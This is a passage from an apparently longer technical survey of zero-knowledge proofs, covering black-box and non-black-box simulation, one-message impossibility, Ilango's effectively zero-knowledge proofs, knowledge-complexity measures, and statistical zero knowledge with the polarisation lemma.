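The simulators in the previous section sent messages to the verifier's program, read its replies and rewound it, but never used its code. *Lower Bounds for Zero Knowledge on the Internet* (Kilian, Petrank and Rackoff, 2018; first appeared in 1998) explains the stronger definition this suggests. A protocol is black-box zero-knowledge if a single simulator $S$ works for every efficient verifier $V^*$, using only the ability to run it. This changes the order of the quantifiers from "for every $V^*$ there is an $S$" to "there is an $S$ that works for every $V^*$", which is possible because $S$ can interact with the $V^*$ it has to imitate.

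Rewinding is enough for sessions that run in sequence, but it may fail when they overlap.

Running all the rounds of the isomorphism protocol in parallel saves time. But Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showed that a three-message protocol with a small chance of error can have a black-box simulator only if the verifier could have decided the claim without any prover. The parallel version therefore has no black-box simulator unless there is an efficient test for isomorphism. The usual remedy is to have the verifier commit to all its questions before the prover sends anything. The simulator can then let the verifier open the questions once, rewind to just after the commitments, and prepare the right answers to all of them.

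On a network, a dishonest verifier can also interleave its sessions. Kilian and colleagues consider four-message protocols, in which the verifier asks two questions and gets a reply after each. Their verifier runs sessions 1 to $k$ in order, stopping each one after the first reply, and then finishes them in reverse order. Each question depends on everything said so far.

A simulator that rewinds in the obvious way now takes too long to run. To simulate session 1, it has to read the second question, go back, and change its first reply. But that changes the questions in sessions 2 to $k$, so it has to simulate all of those again. Session 2 likewise doubles the work for the sessions nested inside it. The total is about $2^k$ runs, which is more than a billion for 30 sessions.

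Kilian and colleagues proved that a cleverer black-box simulator cannot solve this problem. If a four-message protocol always accepts true claims and has a black-box simulator for such overlapping sessions, the verifier could have efficiently determined by itself whether the claims were true. Their proof turns the simulator into an efficient prover, which makes the original prover unnecessary. The result holds even though the order of the messages is fixed and both parties know it in advance.

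Protocols with more rounds give the simulator more places to rewind. Researchers later found that slightly more than $\log^2 k$ rounds are enough for all of NP, where $k$ is now a security parameter and the number of sessions is at most polynomial in $k$. Black-box simulation needs at least roughly $\log k$ rounds. Other designs use only a few rounds but restrict the network. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and Amit Sahai assumed known limits on how fast and how slowly messages can arrive, and others required every verifier to register a public key before any proof starts.

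None of this shows that overlapping sessions leak anything, because there could be simulators that aren't black-box. Kilian and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to use a verifier's internal workings in a simulator, so an impossibility result for black boxes seemed to settle the matter. In 2001 Boaz Barak found a way to use them. Goldreich notes in *Zero-Knowledge* that every known proof of security in the previous 15 years had used the adversary's program as a black box.

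Barak gives the simulator a second way to complete the proof. Roughly, the prover first commits to a string, and the verifier then sends a long random string $r$. The prover must show that either the claim is true or the commitment contains a program that outputs $r$ when given the commitment as input. This last step must hide which alternative the prover relied on. An honest prover relies on the claim. A cheating prover can't use the other alternative, because it would have to predict $r$ before the verifier chose it. But the simulator has the verifier's code and can commit to it. That code outputs $r$ when given the commitment, so the simulator can complete the proof without a witness or any rewinding.

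According to *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* (Barak, Lindell and Vadhan, 2004), Barak's protocol covers all of NP, needs only a constant number of rounds, and stays zero-knowledge across any number of overlapping sessions up to a polynomial fixed in advance. Its verifier sends only coin tosses. Goldreich and Krawczyk had shown that no black-box simulator could work for a constant-round protocol of this kind unless the claims were easy to decide. Ruling out black-box simulators therefore doesn't rule out all simulators. However, Barak's protocol is only an argument, so its soundness depends on limits to the prover's computing power.

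For quantum verifiers the definition has the same form, except that $V^*$ and $S$ can be quantum programs and $H$ can be a quantum state. Rewinding then needs John Watrous's quantum rewinding lemma, which covers the isomorphism protocol. In the colouring protocol, the chance of a correct guess isn't quite fixed, because the closed commitments might slightly influence which edge the verifier picks. Watrous's method tolerates such small deviations, so the colouring protocol is also safe if its commitments withstand quantum computers.

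### Why one message is too few

Goldreich and Yair Oren showed in 1994 that a prover cannot simply write down a zero-knowledge proof and send it, the way one can with other proofs, except for claims the verifier could decide alone.

If a zero-knowledge proof is a single message, the simulator and the verifier together give an efficient way to decide whether the claim is true. The simulator must be able to write a message that looks like a real proof of any true claim, so we can run it on the claim and give its output to the verifier. If the claim is true, the verifier accepts, because it can't tell the output from a real proof. If the claim is false, the verifier must almost always reject, because otherwise a cheating prover could run the simulator and send the same message. This test fails for longer conversations, because the simulator can make its record by rewinding the verifier, and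 a cheating prover can't use such a record to convince a live verifier.

Allowing two messages, a question from the verifier and an answer from the prover, doesn't help much. A dishonest verifier can send its auxiliary input $H$ as its question. The simulator must then answer $H$ without knowing the coin tosses that produced it, and rewinding doesn't help because the question is always the same. This puts the simulator in the position of an ordinary prover. We can therefore decide whether a claim is true by generating a question as the honest verifier would, letting the simulator answer it, and checking whether the honest verifier would accept.

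Goldreich and Oren's theorem needs no unproved assumptions and, as Barak and colleagues note, also applies to arguments. But its two-message case relies on auxiliary input. Without auxiliary input, Barak and colleagues could rule out two-message zero-knowledge proofs for NP-complete problems only under fairly unusual assumptions, and only for proofs in which the verifier always accepts true claims. They also found that if a conjecture by Silvio Micali about short one-message arguments holds, some form of two-message zero-knowledge argument exists.

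Goldreich and Krawczyk's result rules out black-box simulators for three-message protocols. With four messages, the answer depends on whether the protocol is an argument or a proof. Kilian and colleagues mention four-message zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP, given a suitable one-way function. For proofs, *On the Round Complexity of Zero-Knowledge Proofs Based on One-Way Permutations* cites Jonathan Katz's result that four messages are enough only for claims whose truth and falsehood both have short witnesses that a verifier can check with the help of coin tosses. Hardly anyone expects this of three-colourability, since there seems to be no short way to certify that a graph has no three-colouring.

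The one-message case also explains why a zero-knowledge proof needs some chance of error. A verifier with perfect soundness never accepts a false claim, even if all its coin tosses come up zero. With those tosses fixed, the prover could write out the whole exchange in one message.

### A random string that both parties can see

Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali proposed in 1988 that the prover and verifier could share a public random string instead of exchanging messages back and forth. The prover then sends a single message. Kilian and Petrank stress that completeness, soundness and zero knowledge all depend on the string being random.

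An older construction by Uriel Feige, Dror Lapidot and Adi Shamir works like Barak's second alternative. It uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program $G$ that turns a random seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The prover and verifier share a string $r$ of $2n$ bits, and the prover shows that either the claim is true or $G$ produces $r$ from some seed. The proof must be witness indistinguishable, meaning the verifier can't tell which of several witnesses the prover used.

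There are $2^{2n}$ possible strings $r$ but only $2^n$ seeds, so the chance that a random $r$ comes from a seed is at most $2^{-n}$. With $n=100$ this will never happen in practice, so the proof is sound. The simulator, however, produces the shared string itself, so it can pick a seed, set $r$ to the output of $G$ on that seed, and use the seed as its witness. No efficient judge can tell that $r$ isn't truly random or that the proof used the seed.

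Goldreich and Oren's argument no longer applies, because the simulator can choose $r$ and a cheating prover can't. If the prover had any influence over $r$, it could plant a seed and then prove anything, so everyone has to trust whoever generated $r$. The Fiat–Shamir method, another common way to remove the conversation, computes the verifier's questions with a hash function.

### A simulator that nobody can rule out

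Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, showed how to send a proof in one message, with no shared string and perfect soundness. This doesn't contradict Goldreich and Oren, because his proofs have no simulator. Zero knowledge normally requires that a simulator exist, but he requires only that nobody can feasibly prove that none exists.

We fix a formal system whose proofs are efficient to check, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Let $\lambda$ be the security parameter, and let $X_\lambda$ be the statement that the prover has a simulator at level $\lambda$. The usual definition of zero knowledge requires $X_\lambda$ to be true. Ilango calls a prover effectively zero-knowledge with respect to ZFC if, roughly, every ZFC proof of "not $X_\lambda$" is longer than any fixed power of $\lambda$. This condition is weaker than the usual one, because if $X_\lambda$ is true and ZFC is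 sound, then ZFC has no proof of "not $X_\lambda$" of any length.

The construction needs a sequence of logical formulas $\psi_\lambda$ that an efficient program can write down. They are all unsatisfiable, meaning no choice of true and false for their variables makes them true, but ZFC has no short proofs of this. To prove that a formula $\varphi$ is satisfiable, the prover again uses two alternatives, sending a one-message, witness-indistinguishable proof that either $\varphi$ or $\psi_\lambda$ is satisfiable. Since $\psi_\lambda$ is unsatisfiable, the verifier never accepts a false claim.

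Now suppose that $\psi_\lambda$ did have a satisfying choice. A simulator could have that choice built in and use it as its witness for every $\varphi$, and witness indistinguishability would hide the substitution. So if $\psi_\lambda$ were satisfiable, there would be a simulator. Anyone who proved that there is no simulator would therefore have proved that $\psi_\lambda$ is unsatisfiable, and ZFC has no short proof of that. (Strictly, the formulas must be hard for ZFC plus an axiom stating that the witness-indistinguishable proof is secure.)

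By Goldreich and Oren's theorem, either the verifier isn't perfectly sound or the prover has no simulator. To rule out a simulator, one would first have to prove soundness, which again means proving that $\psi_\lambda$ is unsatisfiable.

An unprovable defect is as good as no defect because a successful attack would give a proof of the defect. Suppose an attacker, given $\varphi$ and a proof from Ilango's prover, often finds a satisfying choice for $\varphi$, although nobody can do this efficiently from $\varphi$ alone. If a simulator existed, the attacker wouldn't need the prover and so would have to fail. In a suitable formal system, this conditional statement has a short proof. But we can run the attacker and watch it succeed, and a record of the computation is a short proof that it does. Together, these give a short proof that no simulator exists, which is impossible, so there is no such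 attacker.

The same reasoning works for every security property that Ilango calls falsifiable, meaning that one can efficiently test whether a given attacker breaks it. Even the property in the example, that the proof doesn't help anyone find a witness, was new for one-message proofs without a shared string. Earlier constructions needed advice that nobody knew how to compute.

Ilango makes three assumptions. The first is that one-message, witness-indistinguishable proofs exist, which follows from several standard cryptographic assumptions. The second is that any problem that can be solved efficiently with coin tosses can also be solved efficiently without them. He needs this because an attacker's success is a probability, which a formal proof has to establish by a calculation without coin tosses. The third is a version of Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák's 1989 conjecture that there is no optimal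 proof system, one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any other system. If the conjecture holds, then for every proof system there is an efficiently generated sequence of unsatisfiable formulas that have no short refutations in that system. Proving the conjecture would also show that NP differs from coNP, the class of claims whose falsehood has short witnesses, so nobody expects a proof soon.

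The conjecture doesn't specify which formulas to use. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) describes the second alternative as a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. This is slightly too simple, because Pudlák showed that ZFC does have short proofs that it contains no short contradictions. Ilango's concrete candidate adds an axiom to ZFC stating that ZFC is consistent. The formula $\psi_\lambda$ is the statement that this stronger system has a proof of length at most $\lambda$ of a contradiction. He conjectures that ZFC has no short refutation of $\psi_\lambda$.

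In *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, Krajíček (2026) raises a more basic problem. The verifier relies on $\psi_\lambda$ being unsatisfiable, but a verifier that reasons in ZFC can't prove this and has to take soundness on trust. If it adds the missing fact as an axiom, the proofs are no longer effectively zero-knowledge with respect to the strengthened system. So soundness and secrecy hold together only relative to a fixed set of axioms. This looks less serious in practice than in logic, because most people would trust the consistency of ZFC far more readily than the assumptions behind ordinary encryption, and believing that ZFC is consistent doesn't tell an attacker how to recover a witness. Krajíček also shows how to get a real simulator by choosing the hard formulas with a shared random string, which Ilango's construction didn't need. This result assumes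 another conjecture about proof lengths.

Someone who receives an effective zero-knowledge proof can forward it, and it will convince the next reader just as well. A true simulator for a one-message proof would rule this out, since the verifier could have produced the message alone. Sahai told Quanta that it is hard to think of a real-life situation where effective zero knowledge "wouldn't be good enough", but forwarding is at least one. Ilango acknowledges this exception and points out that proofs with a shared random string have the same weakness. His method also satisfies only security definitions that can be stated as a game an attacker must not win, not those that require a simulator.

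Even if optimal proof systems do exist, part of the idea may still work. Ilango suggests basing $\psi_\lambda$ on an open problem, a strong form of the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz process repeatedly halves a number $n$ if it is even and replaces it by $(3n+1)/2$ if it is odd. The strong conjecture says that this always reaches 1 within $100\ln n$ steps. One can write a formula that is satisfiable only if some 128-bit number is a counterexample. If the strong conjecture is true, the proofs are sound, and anyone who found a successful attack on their secrecy would, given the cryptographic assumptions, have proved the conjecture for all 128-bit numbers. As far as Ilango knows, nobody has such a proof.

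## Can the knowledge a proof gives away be measured?

The definition of zero-knowledge doesn't distinguish between a protocol that gives away one bit and one that gives away the whole witness. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, use factoring to show why the difference matters. Let $N$ be the product of two secret primes, each with remainder 3 when divided by 4. Every quadratic residue modulo $N$ then has four square roots, exactly one of which is itself a residue. Suppose the prover knows the primes and, for any residue the verifier picks, offers to say whether this root is odd or even.

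One answer does little to help the verifier factor $N$. If one were enough, the verifier could guess it and factor $N$ half the time. But the verifier can factor $N$ with as many answers as $N$ has binary digits, or about 2,000 for a 600-digit number.

We can work through this with $N = 161 = 7 \times 23$. The verifier picks 3 and squares it to get 9. The prover uses a different root of 9, which the verifier wants to find. That root is 95, and $95^2 = 9025$ leaves remainder 9 modulo 161. The verifier multiplies 9 by 4 and asks about 36, whose root is $2 \times 95 = 190$, or 29 modulo 161. (Doubling gives the right root because 2 is a residue modulo 161. Other numbers need a more complicated method.) The prover answers that this root is "odd". If the unknown root were below 80.5, its double would be below 161 and therefore even, so the root must be above 80.5. The verifier keeps multiplying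 by 4 and asking about the result, and each answer halves the range. After seven answers only 95 is left. Since 95 and 3 have the same square modulo 161, 161 divides $95^2 - 3^2 = 92 \times 98$, and 92 shares the factor 23 with 161.

### The measure of 1985

Goldwasser and colleagues already had a measure in mind in their first paper. If the reporter at his typewriter has a 1/4 chance of producing an honest conversation with the police officer, she will tell him at most two bits, because $1/4 = 2^{-2}$. If his chance is 1 in $2^{100}$, she could tell him as many as 100 bits, so he should call her right away. They added that even the two bits might not be useful.

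Their formal definition was slightly different. The prover communicates at most $k$ bits if some simulator's output is close enough to the real conversation that no efficient test can tell them apart with an advantage above $1 - 2^{-k}$, plus a negligible amount. Goldreich and Petrank found two faults in this definition. Suppose a prover tosses a coin, reveals a Hamiltonian tour if it comes up heads, and sends nothing otherwise. A simulator that always sends nothing is right half the time, so by this definition the prover leaks one bit, the same as a prover who says only whether the graph has a tour.

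The other fault is in the negligible allowance. When $k$ grows faster than $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the claim, $2^{-k}$ is negligible, so the permitted advantage is effectively 1 and any output passes. By this definition, no protocol leaks much more than $\log n$ bits, even if the prover sends the verifier a long secret. Goldwasser and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the definition and left it out of the 1989 version.

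### Three ways to help a simulator

Goldreich and Petrank wanted a measure that never exceeds the number of bits the prover sends, but equals it for some protocols. They proposed three ways to measure how much help the simulator needs to imitate the verifier's view. Each gives zero exactly when the protocol is zero-knowledge. The protocol with a single odd-or-even answer shows how the three measures differ.

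In the hint measure, a protocol leaks at most $k$ bits if, for every efficient verifier, some simulator succeeds when given a suitable string of at most $k$ bits. The string may depend on the claim but not on anyone's coin tosses. This restriction is severe in the example, because the verifier may pick its residue at random and the same hint has to work for every choice. A prime factor of $N$ would work, since it lets the simulator compute any root. But for a 600-digit $N$ this hint is about 1,000 bits long, and Goldreich and Petrank don't know whether a much shorter one exists.

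In the oracle measure, the simulator may make up to $k$ yes-or-no queries to an oracle, an outside source of answers with unlimited computing power. After the verifier picks a residue, the simulator can use one query to find whether the root is odd, so the protocol leaks at most one bit. The simulator may also fail in up to half of its runs, provided that its output in the other runs is statistically close to the real view.

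In the fraction measure, the simulator gets no help, but only a share of its runs has to be good. For each true claim $x$ there must be a set $S_x$ of sequences of coin tosses such that

$$\Pr[\text{the simulator's coins fall in } S_x]\ \ge\ 2^{-k},$$

and the output of the runs in $S_x$, taken by themselves, must be statistically close to the real view. The simulator doesn't have to know which runs are good. In the example it can guess "odd" or "even" at random. Half its runs are right, so again the protocol leaks at most one bit.

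This also covers the prover who reveals a tour on heads. Half of the good runs must contain a tour, as in real sessions, so a simulator that always sends nothing has no suitable set $S_x$.

The fraction measure also applies to the familiar difficulty of running rounds in parallel. The simulator for $t$ parallel rounds of the isomorphism protocol guesses all the requests correctly with probability $2^{-t}$, so the protocol leaks at most $t$ bits. Twenty parallel rounds leak at most 20 bits, and possibly none. The same bound holds for Blum's protocol for Hamiltonian tours if we compare views computationally. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, every claim in NP has a proof that uses a fixed number of messages, has a negligible chance of error, and leaks at most slightly more than $\log n$ bits.

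### Where the measures agree

The oracle and fraction measures look quite different, but Goldreich and Petrank proved that they never differ by more than a constant:

$$k_{\text{fraction}} - 1\ \le\ k_{\text{oracle}}\ \le\ k_{\text{fraction}} + 4.$$

A simulator without an oracle can guess all $k$ answers. It guesses them all correctly with probability $2^{-k}$, and when it does, it produces output at least half the time. So in at least a $2^{-(k+1)}$ fraction of its runs, it guesses correctly and produces output.

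The other direction takes more work. Suppose one run in eight is good, so that $k = 3$. The new simulator draws seven random sequences of coin tosses, shows them to the oracle, and asks which is the first good one. The oracle replies with a number from 1 to 7, or 0 if none is good, which takes three bits. The chance that none is good is $(7/8)^7$, about 39 per cent, which is within the permitted half. For $k = 100$ the list would be far too long to write down, so Goldreich and Petrank generate it from three random strings in such a way that any three entries are independent. The oracle sometimes has to refuse to answer so that every good sequence remains equally likely, and this accounts for the few extra bits.

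The hint measure can be far larger than the other two. Goldreich and Petrank constructed a protocol in which the prover sends a single bit, yet no hint of polynomial length allows a simulation. They rejected the measure because this breaks their rule that a prover cannot leak more than it sends. The measure does work well when the leak is a fixed fact about the claim. For example, a prover can show that at least one of two statements is true by choosing a true one and proving it in zero knowledge. The hint only has to identify the chosen statement, which takes one bit.

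Small changes to the oracle measure can also matter. If the simulator is not allowed to give up, the count rises by little more than $\log\log n$. But counting the average number of questions may lower it dramatically. Suppose that once in 10,000 sessions the prover sends 100 bits that the verifier could not have computed. The simulator then needs only 0.01 questions on average, although it needs 100 in the session where the disclosure happens. This average could be reassuring to someone who runs the protocol once but quite misleading to someone who runs it every day.

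The measures also differ when a protocol is repeated in sequence. By the hint measure, repetition leaks nothing more, because a hint that works for one session works for all later ones. By the oracle and fraction measures, $t$ sessions may leak about $t$ times as much as one, and the odd-or-even answers show why a measure should allow this. But repetition doesn't always increase the leak. Goldreich and Petrank describe a prover who sends a random nonresidue $y$ of a kind that nobody knows how to sample efficiently from $N$ alone. The verifier can make any number of others by multiplying $y$ by random squares, so further messages from the prover add nothing.

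### What a small leak implies

Knowledge complexity can also be defined for a kind of claim, such as the claim that a graph is three-colourable, rather than for a single protocol. It is then the number of bits leaked by the least revealing interactive proof for that kind of claim. In *Computational Complexity and Knowledge Complexity*, Goldreich, Ostrovsky and Petrank (1995) asked which kinds of claims have proofs that leak only logarithmically many bits (at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$) when the judge of the imitation has unlimited time. They showed that an efficient randomized program with an oracle for NP can decide all such claims. Until then, nobody could rule out that every claim in PSPACE had a proof leaking a single bit.

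Their argument turns the simulator into a prover, an idea they credit to Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*. At each step, the new prover chooses its next message with the same probabilities as the simulator, given the conversation so far. It talks to the honest verifier. If the claim is false, the verifier almost never accepts, because the proof is sound against every prover. If the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least about $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-k}$. For $k = 10$ this is one session in 2,048, which a program can detect by running enough sessions. When $k$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$, the number of sessions needed stays polynomial. The program uses the NP oracle to find runs of the simulator that agree with the conversation so far, which may be hard to do otherwise.

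This result has no bearing on three-colouring, since a program with an oracle for NP can ask the oracle whether a graph is three-colourable. Petrank and Tardos proved a result that does in *On the Knowledge Complexity of NP*. They showed that if a kind of claim has a proof with a logarithmic statistical leak, then true claims of that kind can be proved, and false ones refuted, by interactive proofs that use a fixed number of messages and may reveal anything.

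If three-colourability had a proof with such a small leak, then a prover could convince a verifier in a few messages that a graph has no three-colouring. An earlier theorem shows that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. The hierarchy starts with NP, which consists of claims that some string passes an efficient test. At the next level, the claim is that some string passes the test when paired with every possible second string, and higher levels add further alternations of "some" and "every". If the hierarchy collapsed, adding alternations beyond some level would not make any new claims expressible. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse, so they don't expect NP-complete claims to have proofs that leak only logarithmically many bits in the statistical sense.

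This is consistent with every claim in NP having a zero-knowledge proof if secure commitments exist, because the two results use different judges. In the colouring protocol, only a judge with unlimited time can tell that the simulator's closed boxes hold no colouring. The statistical measure includes this difference, but the computational measure doesn't, so it is zero. If one-way functions exist, the computational measure is zero for every claim that has an interactive proof, so it can still be used to rank protocols but not to distinguish kinds of claims.

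Repeating a leaky protocol lowers the chance of error, but each repetition may leak more. Petrank and Tardos also proved that no method can avoid this tradeoff entirely, under a standard kind of complexity assumption. If a protocol leaks at most $k$ bits and its error is below $2^{-3k}$, the claims it proves lie in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless all of PSPACE lies there, proofs for its hardest claims must leak about one bit for every three halvings of the error.

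The same theorem adds to the case against the hint measure. Repeating a proof doesn't lengthen its hint under that measure, so a proof with a hint of polynomial length could be repeated until its error fell below $2^{-3k}$. So if PSPACE isn't contained in the third level, proofs of its hardest claims need hints longer than any polynomial, even though their provers send only polynomially many bits.

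### Knowing as being able to produce

Philosophers and computer scientists usually use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to study what the verifier has learned, which a number of bits does not describe. In this logic, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the world compatible with what the agent has seen. For example, someone who is told that a coin came up heads can rule out the states in which it came up tails.

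This notion is too broad for zero-knowledge proofs. A number determines its prime factors, so in this sense everyone who has seen a 600-digit number already knows its factors. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same objection in 1985. They noted that the usual logic gives every participant infinite computing power. It also concerns events that some participants don't see, whereas a verifier studies an object in full view.

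In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) defined interactive proofs using a notion they called practical knowledge. They left open whether some formula about knowledge holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. In *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) found such a formula.

In *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, Wang (2020) explains an approach that identifies knowing a fact with being able to generate a witness for it. The witness is a value $y$ that satisfies $R(s,t,y)$, where $R$ can be any efficiently checkable relation, $s$ is the prover's initial state, and $t$ is the verifier's. For example, $R$ could require $y$ to be a prime factor of a given number $N$ or a three-colouring of a given graph. Because $R$ may refer to the prover's secrets, the verifier may not be able to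 check $y$.

A protocol is relation hiding if the following holds for every such $R$, every efficient verifier and every true claim. If the verifier knows that at some point in the session it will be able to generate a suitable $y$ with probability $\lambda$, then it knows that it can already do so at the start with probability at least $\lambda - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. As is usual in epistemic logic, the verifier "knows" a statement if it is true in every state the verifier considers possible. The definition accounts for limits on computing power only in what the verifier can generate.

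Halpern, Pass and Raman proved that an interactive proof is computationally zero-knowledge if and only if it is relation hiding. Zero-knowledge implies relation hiding because the verifier can run the simulator before the session and apply its method to the simulated view to get $y$. If this worked noticeably less often than with a real view, checking $R$ would distinguish the two kinds of view, which zero-knowledge rules out. For the converse, they start from an arbitrary verifier and construct a relation for which that verifier can generate witnesses after the session. Relation hiding then provides a program that generates them beforehand, and this program can be made into a simulator.

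So the existence of a simulator means that talking to the prover doesn't help the verifier produce anything it couldn't have produced before. Variants of the formula cover sessions that overlap and proofs in which the prover must show that it knows a witness.

The survey *Knowledge and Security* (2013) points out that this is far from the usual logical treatment of secrecy, in which a secret is protected if enough states look the same to an outsider. In a zero-knowledge proof there may be only one possible secret, such as the factors of $N$. The survey calls the relationship with classical epistemic logic "essentially unexplored", which seems too strong after the 2009 theorem, although that theorem replaces knowledge of a fact with the ability to generate a witness. Others have since extended epistemic logic. Jaramillo (2021) adds probability to a logic of how knowledge changes as messages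 arrive. Costa and Perini Brogi use a similar logic to verify protocols, but they leave out the mathematics of the encryption, so they need a separate argument that it hides what it should.

The two approaches are related, because a leak of $k$ bits by the fraction measure multiplies the verifier's chance of producing any given secret by at most about $2^k$. Suppose that after a session the verifier could produce some $y$ with probability $\lambda$. Before the session, it could have run the simulator and applied the same method to the result. At least one simulator run in $2^k$ is good, so the verifier would have produced $y$ with probability at least about $\lambda / 2^k$.

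This is why Goldreich, Ostrovsky and Petrank think cryptographers can often tolerate a leak of logarithmic size, at least in a protocol that runs only once, and may gain a faster protocol or one that needs weaker assumptions. If the proof leaks ten bits, an attacker whose chance of success was one in $2^{100}$ still has a chance of at most one in $2^{90}$. With 2,000 odd-or-even answers, the factor is $2^{2000}$, so the bound rules out nothing.

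## Which claims can be proved with secrecy that no computing power can break?

The colouring protocol keeps the secret only as safe as its encryption. The graph isomorphism protocol uses no encryption, and the record of a session doesn't make the secret renaming any easier to find, however much computing power someone has. Someone with enough computing power could still find the renaming from the two graphs alone.

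SZK, short for statistical zero knowledge, is the class of claims that have interactive proofs in which the simulator's output is statistically close to the verifier's view. It includes graph isomorphism and quadratic residuosity, the claim that a number $y$ is a square modulo $x$.

Some questions about lattices also belong to the class. A lattice is the set of points reached from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given vectors, like the corners of a slanted grid in $n$ dimensions. Finding the distance from a given target point to the nearest lattice point is hard. Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser studied an easier version, in which the distance is guaranteed to be either at most $d$ or more than about $\sqrt n \cdot d$, and the task is only to decide which. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem, because nothing is required for inputs in between.

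### Two programs and one sample

Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge*, found a promise problem that is complete for SZK, which means that it belongs to the class and that one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Its definition does not involve provers or secrecy. The input is a pair of programs, $C_0$ and $C_1$, each of which turns random bits into an output string. The distance $\delta$ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, the same sum that defines statistical closeness. It is 0 if the outputs have the same distribution and 1 if the programs have no output in common. The problem is to decide whether $\delta$ is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, given that one of the two is true.

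For graph isomorphism, $C_0$ randomly renames the vertices of $G_0$, and $C_1$ does the same to $G_1$. The distance is 0 if the graphs are isomorphic and 1 if they aren't. For residuosity, $C_0$ outputs $z^2$ and $C_1$ outputs $yz^2$ for a random $z$. For lattices, $C_0$ outputs a random point in a ball of fixed radius around a random lattice point, and $C_1$ does the same after adding the target to the lattice point. The two sets of balls are disjoint if the target is far from the lattice and overlap heavily if it is close. In $n$ dimensions, two balls overlap heavily only if the distance between their centres is at most about the radius divided by $\sqrt n$, which explains the gap in the promise.

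The general translation uses the simulator to build two programs from a proof in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses. One outputs pieces of simulated conversations, and the other outputs the same pieces with the verifier's latest message replaced by fresh random bits. If the claim is true, the simulated verifier messages are almost perfectly random, so the two programs have nearly the same output distribution. If the claim is false but the simulator still produces accepting conversations, its verifier messages must be far from random. Otherwise a cheating prover could convince a real verifier by answering as the simulator does, and the proof would not be sound.

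To prove that two programs are far apart, the prover and verifier can play a version of the swapping game. The verifier secretly tosses a coin $b$, runs $C_b$ and sends the output. The prover then says which program it came from. Its best strategy is to name the program more likely to produce that output, which is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the programs. This probability is at least 5/6 when $\delta$ is at least 2/3, and at most 2/3 when $\delta$ is at most 1/3, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the game enough times.

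An honest verifier already knows $b$, so a simulator can write down $b$ as the prover's reply. But the real prover may be wrong one time in six and the simulator never is, so a judge could tell them apart. The simulation is good enough only if the distance is very close to 1.

### Pushing the distances apart

Sahai and Vadhan's polarisation lemma gives a procedure that turns a pair of programs at distance 2/3 or more into a pair at distance almost 1, and a pair at distance 1/3 or less into a pair at distance almost 0. The procedure is the same in both cases, so anyone can run it without knowing which kind of pair they have.

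The first step lowers both distances, but the smaller one falls much faster. To build a new program $D_b$, we choose $k$ random bits whose XOR is $b$, meaning that the number of ones is even if $b=0$ and odd if $b=1$. We then run $C_0$ for each 0 and $C_1$ for each 1, and output all $k$ results. Suppose that $C_b$ reveals $b$ with probability 2/3 and otherwise outputs a blank. If any of the $k$ results is blank, the output gives no information about $b$, so one can learn $b$ only if every result reveals its bit. The distance is therefore $(2/3)^k$, and for any pair of programs at distance $\delta$, the new distance is $\delta^k$. With $k=20$, a distance of 2/3 becomes about 1 in 3,325 and a distance of 1/3 becomes about 1 in 3.5 billion, so their ratio grows from 2 to about a million.

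The second step raises both distances. The new program runs $D_b$ independently $m$ times with the same $b$ and outputs all the samples. If one sample has distance $\delta$, then the distance for $m$ samples is at most $m\delta$ and at least

$$1-2e^{-m\delta^2/2}.$$

With $m$ equal to 100 million, the smaller distance is at most 0.03, while the larger is at least 0.97.

A third step makes both errors negligible. We take $m$ to be 1.7 billion instead, so that the smaller distance is still below 1/2 and the larger is within $10^{-33}$ of 1. Applying the XOR step again with 100 copies brings the smaller distance below $10^{-31}$ and leaves the larger within $10^{-31}$ of 1. This takes more than three trillion runs of the original programs, too many to be practical. But $k$ only needs to grow like the logarithm of the security parameter, so the number of runs stays polynomial, which is enough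 for the theorem.

The method works only if the square of the larger distance exceeds the smaller, as it does here, since $4/9$ is more than $1/3$. This condition is needed because two pairs of programs at the same distance can differ greatly in how many samples it takes to tell the programs apart. Two coins that land heads 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the time are at distance 0.01, and it takes about 10,000 tosses to distinguish them. A pair of programs that reveal $b$ once in a hundred runs is also at distance 0.01, but about 100 samples are enough. In general, the number of samples needed at distance $\delta$ is somewhere between $1/\delta$ and $1/\delta^2$.

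Now suppose the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so that $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is less than 0.4. The far pair may behave like the coins and the close pair like the programs that occasionally reveal $b$. In that case, after an XOR step with $k=20$, distinguishing the far pair takes about 750 million samples, but distinguishing the close pair takes only about 90 million. Taking more samples would therefore make the close pair distinguishable before the far pair.

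*Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Thomas Holenstein and Renato Renner showed this condition is necessary for any method that chooses which programs to run without looking at them or at their outputs. All known methods work this way, and nobody knows whether a different kind could avoid the condition. Berman and colleagues found that a different measure of distance fits the method better. It is the average, over samples, of the squared difference between the probabilities that the sample came from $C_1$ and from $C_0$. The coins score 0.0001 and the programs that sometimes reveal $b$ score 0.01. Any noticeable gap in this measure can be widened. For example, if both pairs are of the revealing kind, polarisation works for distances 1/2 and 1/3, even though the square of 1/2 is less than 1/3.

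### Proving the opposite

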